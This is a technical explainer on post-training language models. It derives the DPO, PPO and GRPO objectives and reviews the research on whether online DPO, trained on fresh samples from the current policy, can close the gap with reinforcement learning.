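# Whether Online DPO Can Match PPO and GRPO

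## DPO, PPO, GRPO and what training online means

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are three algorithms for the last stage of training a large language model. By then the model has learned to predict text, and it has usually also learned to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning. The last stage trains it to give responses that people prefer or that are correct. PPO and GRPO do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The original form of DPO instead learns from a fixed set of response pairs in which a human or an AI system has already marked the better one.

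DPO is simpler than PPO and GRPO and takes less compute, but in its original form it usually does worse. Researchers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement concerns online DPO, a variant that keeps DPO's loss function but applies it to responses the model has just written.

### The shared objective

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. The language model in training is the *policy*, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights. A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good a response is. The usual goal of training, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is

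$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

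The penalty for drifting from the reference model is there because the reward usually comes from a learned model, which is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find responses that score well but are poorly written. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

The first of these reasons no longer applies when an automatic check supplies the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a critical study of the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, argues that a rule-based check stays accurate however far the policy drifts. Its experiments therefore set $\beta=0$, which also saves the memory needed for the reference model. DPO can't do this because its loss contains both $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

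### From preferences to a reward

Collecting comparisons ("this response is better than that one") is often easier than getting experts to write model answers. To turn comparisons into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of a preference:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

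If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. DPO depends on the fact that only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference.

A *reward model* $r_\phi$ is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers fit it to a dataset of preference pairs, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, by minimizing

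$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

The loss falls as the model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes a large early example. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. The labels were noisy, with labelers agreeing about 73% of the time, and a reward model trained on such data can't learn a more precise standard than the labelers had.

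Mathematics and code tasks often need none of this, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one, or run unit tests, and return 1 or 0. This score is called a *verifiable reward*.

### One step of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. In the language-model version, each step begins with the policy writing a response to every prompt in a batch. The reward model then scores each finished response. A small penalty for drift from the reference policy is also subtracted from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word), in proportion to $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

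Next the algorithm has to decide which tokens deserve the credit. For this it trains another network, the *value network*, which predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. Let $V_t$ be its prediction just before token $t$ and $r_t$ the reward received at that token. The algorithm computes

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

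where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants no greater than 1 that discount later surprises. $\hat A_t$ is the *advantage*: how much better things went from this token on than the value network expected. A token that turns a failing proof into a promising one gets a positive advantage even though the reward itself arrives only at the end.

Last comes the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the policy now gives token $t$, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response. PPO minimizes

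$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much based on one batch. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token that had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 12% doesn't reduce the loss any further; if its advantage is negative, neither does lowering the probability below 8%. This lets the algorithm reuse a batch for several updates before it samples again. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

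PPO's drawback is that it uses a lot of memory. Training requires keeping the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network in memory, and the value network is typically about as large as the policy.

### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to avoid using the value network. According to the paper, a value network takes up memory and is hard to train when the score comes only at the last token, because it has to learn to make accurate predictions at every earlier token.

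GRPO replaces the learned prediction with a plain average. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, the reward model or verifier scores them as $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and response $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in a response has the same advantage, $\hat A_i$. GRPO uses PPO's clipped update with $\hat A_i$ in place of $\hat A_t$. The original version also averages the loss over each response's tokens and adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

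Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update apart from any penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

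Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues against it because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Rewards on these questions have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. Advantages are multiplied by 2 for a question with a 50% success rate and by about 3 for one with a 12.5% success rate. The paper also argues against dividing each response's contribution to the loss by its length, as the original GRPO does. This penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, so the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. The paper drops both divisions and calls the result Dr. GRPO.

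"GRPO" refers to several training setups. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 responses per question, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a single update per batch. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a documentation page for its training library TRL, lists settings from later work, commonly 8 or 16 responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001 or zero.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and avoids reinforcement learning altogether. If the policy may be any probability distribution whatever, the objective has an exact solution, and the DPO loss follows from it in three lines:

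$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\tag{1}$$

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\tag{2}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\tag{3}$$

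Line (1) is the best possible policy. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which are equally likely under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 1. With $\beta=1$, the best policy picks the better response 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model is much smaller.

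$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would require summing a term for every response the model could write, which is infeasible. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of these methods, therefore treats line (1) as impossible to evaluate directly.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives line (2), which still contains $Z(x)$. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical for both, so it cancels. Substituting the expression for the reward into the reward model's loss $\mathcal{L}_R$, and replacing the optimal policy with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, gives line (3).

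The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, which compares the two models' probabilities for the same response, is the *implicit reward*. DPO in effect trains the policy as a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this loses no generality, because for any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some policy's implicit reward differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount doesn't affect preferences between responses to the same prompt.

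At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$ on every pair. With $\beta=0.1$, if the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls only to about 0.626. But long responses have tiny probabilities, and a small change at each of several hundred tokens can multiply into a very large ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's.

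DPO requires the policy, the reference model and a file of preference pairs, but no value network and no sampling during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the field, describes this low barrier to entry as DPO's most important effect. In the original recipe, the reference model generates the responses and people then label them. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public preference datasets instead, but the responses in those datasets often come from another model. When that model is unavailable, they advise first training the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

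### Offline, iterative, semi-online and online

That precaution addresses only part of the mismatch. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two shifts. One exists from the start if a different model wrote the dataset. The other grows during training, because each update changes the policy and its earlier responses become less like what it would write now. Responses from the current policy are *on-policy*, and responses from any other source, including an earlier version of the same model, are *off-policy*.

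However, DPO can also train on newly generated pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, puts offline and online training on a single scale. One copy of the model, the generator, writes responses while another copy trains. The generator receives the trained copy's current weights every $s$ updates, where $s$ is the *synchronization interval*.

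DPO is *offline* when $s=\infty$, where the generator never changes, and *online* when $s=1$, where it changes after every update. *Semi-online* DPO lies in between; Lanchantin and colleagues tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100. The older *iterative* DPO refreshes the generator once per round, after a full pass through the prompts. In Meta's chat experiment, a full pass over 1,000 prompts in batches of 32 took about 32 updates, so a semi-online run with $s=10$ refreshed the generator about three times in the span of one iterative DPO round.

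The interval determines which version of the model generates the responses. Developers choose separately whether to keep the reference model frozen or update it together with the generator. Meta's team updated it in the online and semi-online mathematics runs and kept it frozen in the chat runs. Updating it weakens the constraint on the policy, which is then penalized only for its distance from a recent version of itself.

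The literature uses these terms more loosely than this scale does. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to pick pairs for online DPO, defines the method as drawing on the current or a recent policy, and Guo and colleagues classify iterative DPO as on-policy. So a run that one paper labels online may be semi-online by Meta's definition.

### One step of online DPO

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a plain recipe, which changes only slightly when a verifier takes the reward model's place:

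1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model scores each response, or a verifier marks it right or wrong.
3. The trainer forms a preference pair. With a reward model, the highest-scoring response is the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. With a verifier, Lanchantin and colleagues pick one correct response and one incorrect response at random.
4. The trainer updates the policy with the DPO loss on that pair, passes the new weights to the generator, and starts again.

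For the problem that the policy solved twice in eight attempts, online DPO trains on one of the two correct responses and one of the six wrong ones, and discards the other six responses. GRPO would have used all eight. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, online DPO has no pair to train on and skips the prompt. GRPO's advantages would all be zero in that case too. Such prompts are common, and Lanchantin and colleagues report skipping roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch.

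Online DPO does not need a trained reward model either. Guo and colleagues had the policy write two responses and asked a larger language model which was better. They showed it the responses in both orders and averaged the results, because such judges tend to favor a response for its position. Unlike offline DPO, this method still needs a judge running throughout training.

The update in step 4 treats the new pair as fixed data, just as offline DPO would. The policy's weights affect which responses are sampled, but the trainer ignores that effect when it computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which to change the weights). PPO and GRPO derive their gradient from that effect. Online DPO therefore trains on the policy's own samples, as reinforcement learning does, but uses the same loss as offline DPO.

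### Three differences at once

Set side by side, the methods differ in more than one respect:

| Method | Loss | Who writes the responses | Judge during training | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | DPO, on pairs | A fixed model, before training | None; the labels already exist | No |
| Online DPO | DPO, on pairs | The current policy | Reward model, AI annotator or verifier | No |
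| GRPO | Clipped, on group advantages | The current policy | Reward model or verifier | No |
| PPO | Clipped, on token advantages | The current policy | Reward model or verifier | Yes |

Most early tests compared the top row with the bottom one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is among the more careful. It started both methods from the same model and gave them the same preference data. DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on those pairs to score new responses to the same prompts. PPO performed better on average.

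The two runs used matched data but differed in three other ways. PPO used a different loss and a value network. It learned from responses the policy had just written, while DPO trained only on the old ones. PPO also used a reward model to score thousands of responses that no labeler had seen, which gave it feedback that was not in the original data. Meta's runs with different values of $s$ showed that changing only the freshness of the samples is enough to make offline DPO trail, but they don't show how much the loss and the reward model add. Comparing offline DPO with PPO changes all three at once, so a win for PPO doesn't show which one made the difference.

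## The view that out-of-date samples explain the gap

One explanation for offline DPO's weaker results is that its data goes out of date as the policy changes. If this is the whole problem, the DPO loss is sound, and applying it to samples from the current policy should close the gap with PPO and GRPO.

It isn't obvious that fresh samples should matter much. When a program learns a video game, each attempt gives it new information, because the game returns a true score. In preference training, the score usually comes from a reward model fitted to the same pairs that offline DPO trains on, so new responses add no new human judgments. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) raises this objection before presenting the experiments that remain the strongest evidence for the view.

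### Changing only where the responses come from

The team, at Google DeepMind, used a close relative of DPO called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Both losses depend on the margin by which the policy, compared with the reference model, favors the chosen response over the rejected one:

$$\Delta=\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)}{\beta},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

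Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. Dividing by $\beta$ cancels the $\beta$ in its definition, so $\Delta$ depends only on the two models' probabilities. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin $\Delta$ grows, though more and more slowly. The IPO loss is lowest at a target margin, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$. The researchers didn't run DPO, but they expected their conclusions to hold for it because earlier work by some of them had found that the two losses perform similarly.

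To measure quality without hiring raters, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its judgments as the truth. A preference model reads two responses together and predicts which is better. They then used the golden model to relabel the original dataset and trained the offline policies directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online runs, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to judge pairs of responses that the current policy had just written. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters and came from T5, an older family of Google language models.

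The team repeated this on four datasets: OpenAI's summarization dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chat Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. The golden model scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed, strong baseline on 2,048 prompts. These prompts came from the training data, so the study doesn't test how well the policies generalize to new prompts.

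The researchers plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting policy to compare runs that had drifted equally far. Online and offline runs both improved at first and then got worse, as usually happens when training optimizes too hard for an imperfect measure of quality. At the same KL divergence, the online runs generally won more often, and they peaked higher on all four datasets. Their lead was largest on summarization and helpfulness. The researchers searched over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline runs but used a single setting for the online ones, so tuning doesn't explain the lead.

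### The shuffled replay

The online runs also trained on a much wider range of responses, which could have been their real advantage. To test this, the team saved every labeled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the saved file. A run of 4,000 steps at 32 pairs per step produces 128,000 pairs. Replaying them in their original order repeats the online run, because the same starting weights and batches lead to the same updates. The team confirmed that the two runs matched apart from small numerical differences. Then they shuffled the file and trained again.

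This is the most informative test in the study because the shuffled run changes only the timing and keeps the same loss, starting policy, prompts, responses and labels. A response that the online policy wrote at step 3,000 may arrive at step 100, when the new policy would almost never write it. If online training won because its data was more varied, or because the preference model had labeled many thousands of extra responses, the shuffled run should do as well. Those extra labels are one of the differences that muddle comparisons of offline DPO with PPO. Outside Chat Arena, the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training.

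Performance held steady when the team shuffled the file slightly and fell only after heavier shuffling. This suggests that a policy can learn from slightly old responses, an idea Meta later tested directly by varying the synchronization interval.

There were two exceptions. On Chat Arena, the shuffled run came close to the online one, so the choice of responses mattered more there than their timing. The second exception came when the team replaced IPO with a "best-of-two" loss, which trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair and ignores the worse one. Online training still beat offline training on the datasets other than Chat Arena, but the shuffled run now matched the online run.

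The second exception is evidence that the samples are not the only cause, because the damage done by out-of-date samples depends partly on the loss. With an imitation loss, the wider range of responses explained the online advantage and their order hardly mattered, but with IPO the order mattered a great deal. Imitation always raises the probability of the better response, whereas IPO and DPO control only the margin between the two responses, which can grow even while both become less likely.

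### Response quality, classification and scale

Shuffling might also hurt because it moves some of the weak early responses to the end of training, where they could undo progress. If low-quality data were the problem, an offline policy should do well when trained on pairs from an excellent source. To test this, the team had the final online policies generate both responses in every pair, had the golden model label them, and trained offline policies on these pairs for 20,000 steps. The offline policies improved only slightly on the starting model and remained far worse than the online policies that had generated their data.

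In theory, offline IPO should improve on the policy that generated the data if every possible response has some chance of appearing in the dataset. But a trained policy generates only a narrow range of responses in practice.

Another possible reason is that a policy can meet the IPO target while still almost never writing the preferred response. Suppose the target margin is 5 and the starting policy gives an excellent response a probability of $e^{-150}$. If training raises this to $e^{-145}$ and leaves the rejected response's probability unchanged, the margin reaches 5 and the loss on that pair is zero.

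*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on hallucination in models that read images, makes a related argument: if the reference model gives a chosen response almost no probability, the response's implicit reward becomes enormous and the DPO gradient on that pair vanishes. The gradient does shrink as the implicit reward grows, but this can't be a problem at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero. It shrinks only after the policy has raised the response's probability many times over, though the response can still be far too unlikely to be sampled at that point.

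Tang and colleagues got better results from pairs that stayed close to the starting policy. Pairing one of its responses with one from the online policy at step 800 worked better than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000. The original dataset was also hard to beat. The team had fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses in every pair, so the dataset already resembled the policy's own responses. The mismatch at the start of training was therefore small in these experiments, and most of the gap probably came from the mismatch that grows as the policy changes.

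They also tested whether offline policies write worse responses because they are worse at telling good responses from bad ones. A policy's implicit reward ranks responses, so it can serve as a classifier. Separate preference models of the same size reached 70–90% accuracy on the training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, better classification wasn't associated with a higher win rate. The online policies ranked the pairs in the fixed dataset slightly worse than chance and still wrote the best responses. This test is weaker than the shuffled replay. It shows that a policy's classification can improve without its responses improving, but the team didn't check how online training would fare with a less accurate judge.

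In the last test, the team trained larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, but kept the same small preference model. As the policies grew, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and the shuffled replay narrowed much faster on two of the three datasets tested. If this trend continues, the order of the data may matter much less for today's far larger models than it did for the 770-million-parameter ones.

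### Online DPO against reinforcement learning

The DeepMind team left out PPO because it is designed for on-policy samples and has no obvious offline version, and because they wanted to avoid the complications of training a value network. Their experiments therefore show that fresh samples matter when the loss resembles DPO's, but not that the loss is unimportant, because PPO might have beaten online IPO on the same samples.

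Guo and colleagues compared online DPO with both offline DPO and reinforcement learning. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and used the largest version as the annotator. On a summarization task, human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8% of the time, with ties in the rest. On a helpfulness task, the figures were 59% and 20%. Offline DPO's win rate on summarization began to drop sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. When raters compared summaries from four systems side by side, they preferred online DPO's 58% of the time and none of the others' more than 7% of the time. The others were offline DPO and two systems trained by reinforcement learning, one with a reward model built from human preferences and the other with a reward model built from AI preferences.

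The size of these wins owes a lot to the annotator. Offline DPO learned from human labels, and online DPO from the large model's. When the team used smaller annotators, the advantage over offline DPO disappeared:

| Annotator for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO on summarization |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 36% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82% |

Fresh samples with a poor judge can be worse than old samples with a good one. The annotator also distorts the comparison with reinforcement learning, because the two reinforcement-learning systems used reward models that the team did not update during training. To correct for this, Guo and colleagues trained another online DPO policy with the same reward model as the reinforcement-learning system that learned from AI preferences. The new policy still outperformed that system, though the paper doesn't report by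 how much. It won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with the large annotator, so the quality of the judge mattered a lot on this task.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found something similar on artificial tasks that rewarded a language model only for the length of its responses. When good responses were rare at the start, online DPO learned faster than PPO and reached a better result. Offline DPO also did worse than online DPO. The researchers think that sampling from the current policy produces a useful range of responses, and that the contrast between good and bad ones gives a strong training signal in each batch. They warn that online DPO won't always beat PPO. Rewarding length is also very different from rewarding the solution of a hard problem.

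### When fresh samples should matter

How much fresh samples help seems to depend on how far the policy has to move. In one artificial task, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded the shortest possible responses, which the reference model rarely wrote. In another, they rewarded responses close to the average length in the dataset, which the reference model wrote often. They trained with PPO, using 64 responses per update, and varied how many responses the policy wrote before each round of updates, from 64 to 256. With a larger batch, the later updates in a round used older responses.

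Fresher responses led to faster learning and better results on the first task but made almost no difference on the second. They also helped two other reinforcement-learning methods in a more realistic test, where a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to follow instructions.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain mathematically why a policy that has to move far is at risk when its data stays put. They use the idea of *coverage*, which compares how often a policy writes a response with how often that response appears in the data. If the reference model wrote the data, *global coverage* requires a single number $C$ such that

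$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every prompt, response and policy }\pi.$$

This condition is very demanding because, for any response, there is a possible policy that always writes it. The reference model would therefore have to give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a 10% probability has a probability of $10^{-100}$, so $C$ must be at least $10^{100}$. *Local coverage* sets the same kind of limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

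Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage. A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference model writes only the first two:

| Response | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 73% | 7.3% |
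| Second | 50% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Every preference pair compares the first response with the second. Policies A and B favor the first over the second by the same ratio, so they have exactly the same DPO loss. Yet policy B nearly always writes a response that no labeler has seen, and its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. (A real language model gives no response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the divergence would be very large.)

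The problem would show up quickly in PPO because PPO samples from the policy. Policy B would generate the third response nine times out of ten and receive a huge penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the policy found by PPO has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$.

The shuffled replay is compatible with this argument, even though it gave offline training much wider coverage and brought little benefit. The replay covers responses that the online policy wrote during its own training, but a policy that trains on them in a different order may drift to responses that neither the original dataset nor the replay contains.

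Song and colleagues tested this theory by adding fresh samples, but no new labels, to offline DPO. Their method, HyPO, trains on the old preference pairs and uses new responses from the current policy only to measure and penalize its KL divergence. On summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44% to 51% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Fresh samples therefore helped even without labels, but HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the same task.

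The 2024 proof doesn't cover online DPO. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze a version that collects a new batch of pairs in each round. If the first batch is large enough, the policy moves closer to the best one. It then writes more informative responses, which make the next update more accurate, and so on. Leaving out constants, the number of pairs needed to bring the error in the policy's parameters down to $\varepsilon$ is

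$$C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for online DPO}\qquad\text{and at least}\qquad \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for any offline method},$$

where $C$ now measures how well the starting policy covers the best one. For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying $C$ are about 4.6 and 10,000. The offline bound describes the worst case and applies to every method that learns only from pairs written by the starting policy, so no change of loss can remove it.

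The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the policy class contains the best policy, which rules out misspecification. It explains why online DPO should beat offline DPO, and the paper's experiments support this, but it can't show that online DPO matches PPO when these assumptions fail. Kim and colleagues also describe a way of choosing responses, worked out before training, that needs only two rounds, so well-chosen data can partly replace constant resampling.

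### When another model's responses help

The 2024 experiments mostly used small models that are now old. Later work supports the general claim that a policy learns well from its own responses, but in some cases responses from other models work better.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared training the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM on its own pairs with training it on pairs written by a 3-billion-parameter model. With its own pairs, DPO came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. With the other model's pairs, the gains over the untrained model never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. The paper concludes that which model wrote the data matters and the data's quality does not, but pairs written by a smaller model are a poor test of high-quality data.

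*InCo-DPO* (2025) ran that test by training a base version of Mistral with DPO, once on the model's own responses and once on responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model. The stronger model's responses produced clearly better results. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned, did better with their own responses. A plausible explanation is that the base model rarely wrote good answers, so the better examples helped more than the mismatch hurt. The Mistral result conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that excellent responses barely helped an offline policy. Tang and colleagues used a much smaller model and took both responses in each pair from the same highly trained policy, but no experiment has shown which difference matters.

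The type of task matters too. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on either its own responses or responses from a pool of other models, and used the same reward model to label both sets. They then compared win rates on different kinds of prompts from one chat benchmark:

| Type of prompt | Change in win rate from using the model's own responses |
|---|---|
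| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Mathematics | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

Over the whole benchmark, the two sources were nearly tied, at 27.3% for the model's own responses and 27.9% for other models' responses, while an equal mix reached 29.4%. Li and Khashabi suggest that other models add variety, because a single model often begins its responses in the same way. They call the model's own responses on-policy, but they collected them only once, before training. Both runs were therefore offline DPO, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model kept writing new responses as it learned.

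Fresh sampling also limits online preference training to what the policy produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, points out. If the policy never writes a correct proof, no judge can mark one as the better response. A stronger model's responses can get around this, which may be why they helped the Mistral base model. PPO and GRPO face the same limit when they learn only from the policy's own samples, so this limit can't explain why either would beat online DPO.

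## The view that the DPO loss itself falls short

According to a second view, better samples narrow the gap but can't close it, because a policy can score perfectly on the DPO loss and still be bad. Xu, Fu and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* in April 2024. They wanted to know why models trained with DPO did well on academic benchmarks while the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Their models are now old and their record scores have been beaten, but researchers still argue over their reasoning.

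### Too many solutions

Xu and colleagues compared two sets of policies. The PPO set contains the policies produced by fitting a reward model to a preference dataset and then optimizing that reward perfectly, with the usual KL penalty. The DPO set contains the policies that minimize the DPO loss on the same dataset. They proved that the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so some policies that minimize the DPO loss are outside the PPO set.

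The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. If a reward model fits the pairs as well as possible, the implicit reward of its optimal policy gives the same score gaps, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. No other policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then fit the pairs better than the best reward model.

A counterexample, which is a more extreme version of the three-response example from Song and colleagues, proves the second half. The dataset contains a single pair, in which the first response beats the second, and the third response is never compared with either.

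| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| PPO's solution | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One of DPO's solutions | 10% | 0% | 90% |

If the policy gives the first response probability $a$ and the second probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\Big(1+\big(\tfrac{b}{a}\big)^{\beta}\Big),$$

which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$. As in Song and colleagues' example, the loss ignores where the rest of the probability goes, while PPO's KL penalty, which would be infinite here, rules out the third response.

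The theorem describes which policies the loss allows, but training may never reach the bad ones. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if the reference model gives an unseen response zero probability, DPO training keeps it at zero, because each update changes a response's probability in proportion to its current value.

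Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so this proof doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the reference model gives the three responses 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, and that training can adjust each response's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) separately. A DPO update raises the first score, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. Once the first two scores have moved by 3 each, the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The third response has become less likely than it was at the start, and training is moving toward PPO's solution.

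A neural network can't adjust each score separately, because the same weights produce all of them. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, with data covering only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy away from them. Ma and colleagues ran a less extreme version with 20 prompts and 20 responses and saw no clear problem of this kind, as hiding 40% of the pairs from the training data didn't lower DPO's reward. They concluded that PPO's advantage on unseen responses comes less from its loss than from the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

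### What fresh samples would do to the counterexample

The counterexample depends on a response that is never compared with the others, but online DPO would soon compare it. If a policy writes the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time, 57% of batches of eight will contain both. A judge can then mark the worse one as rejected.
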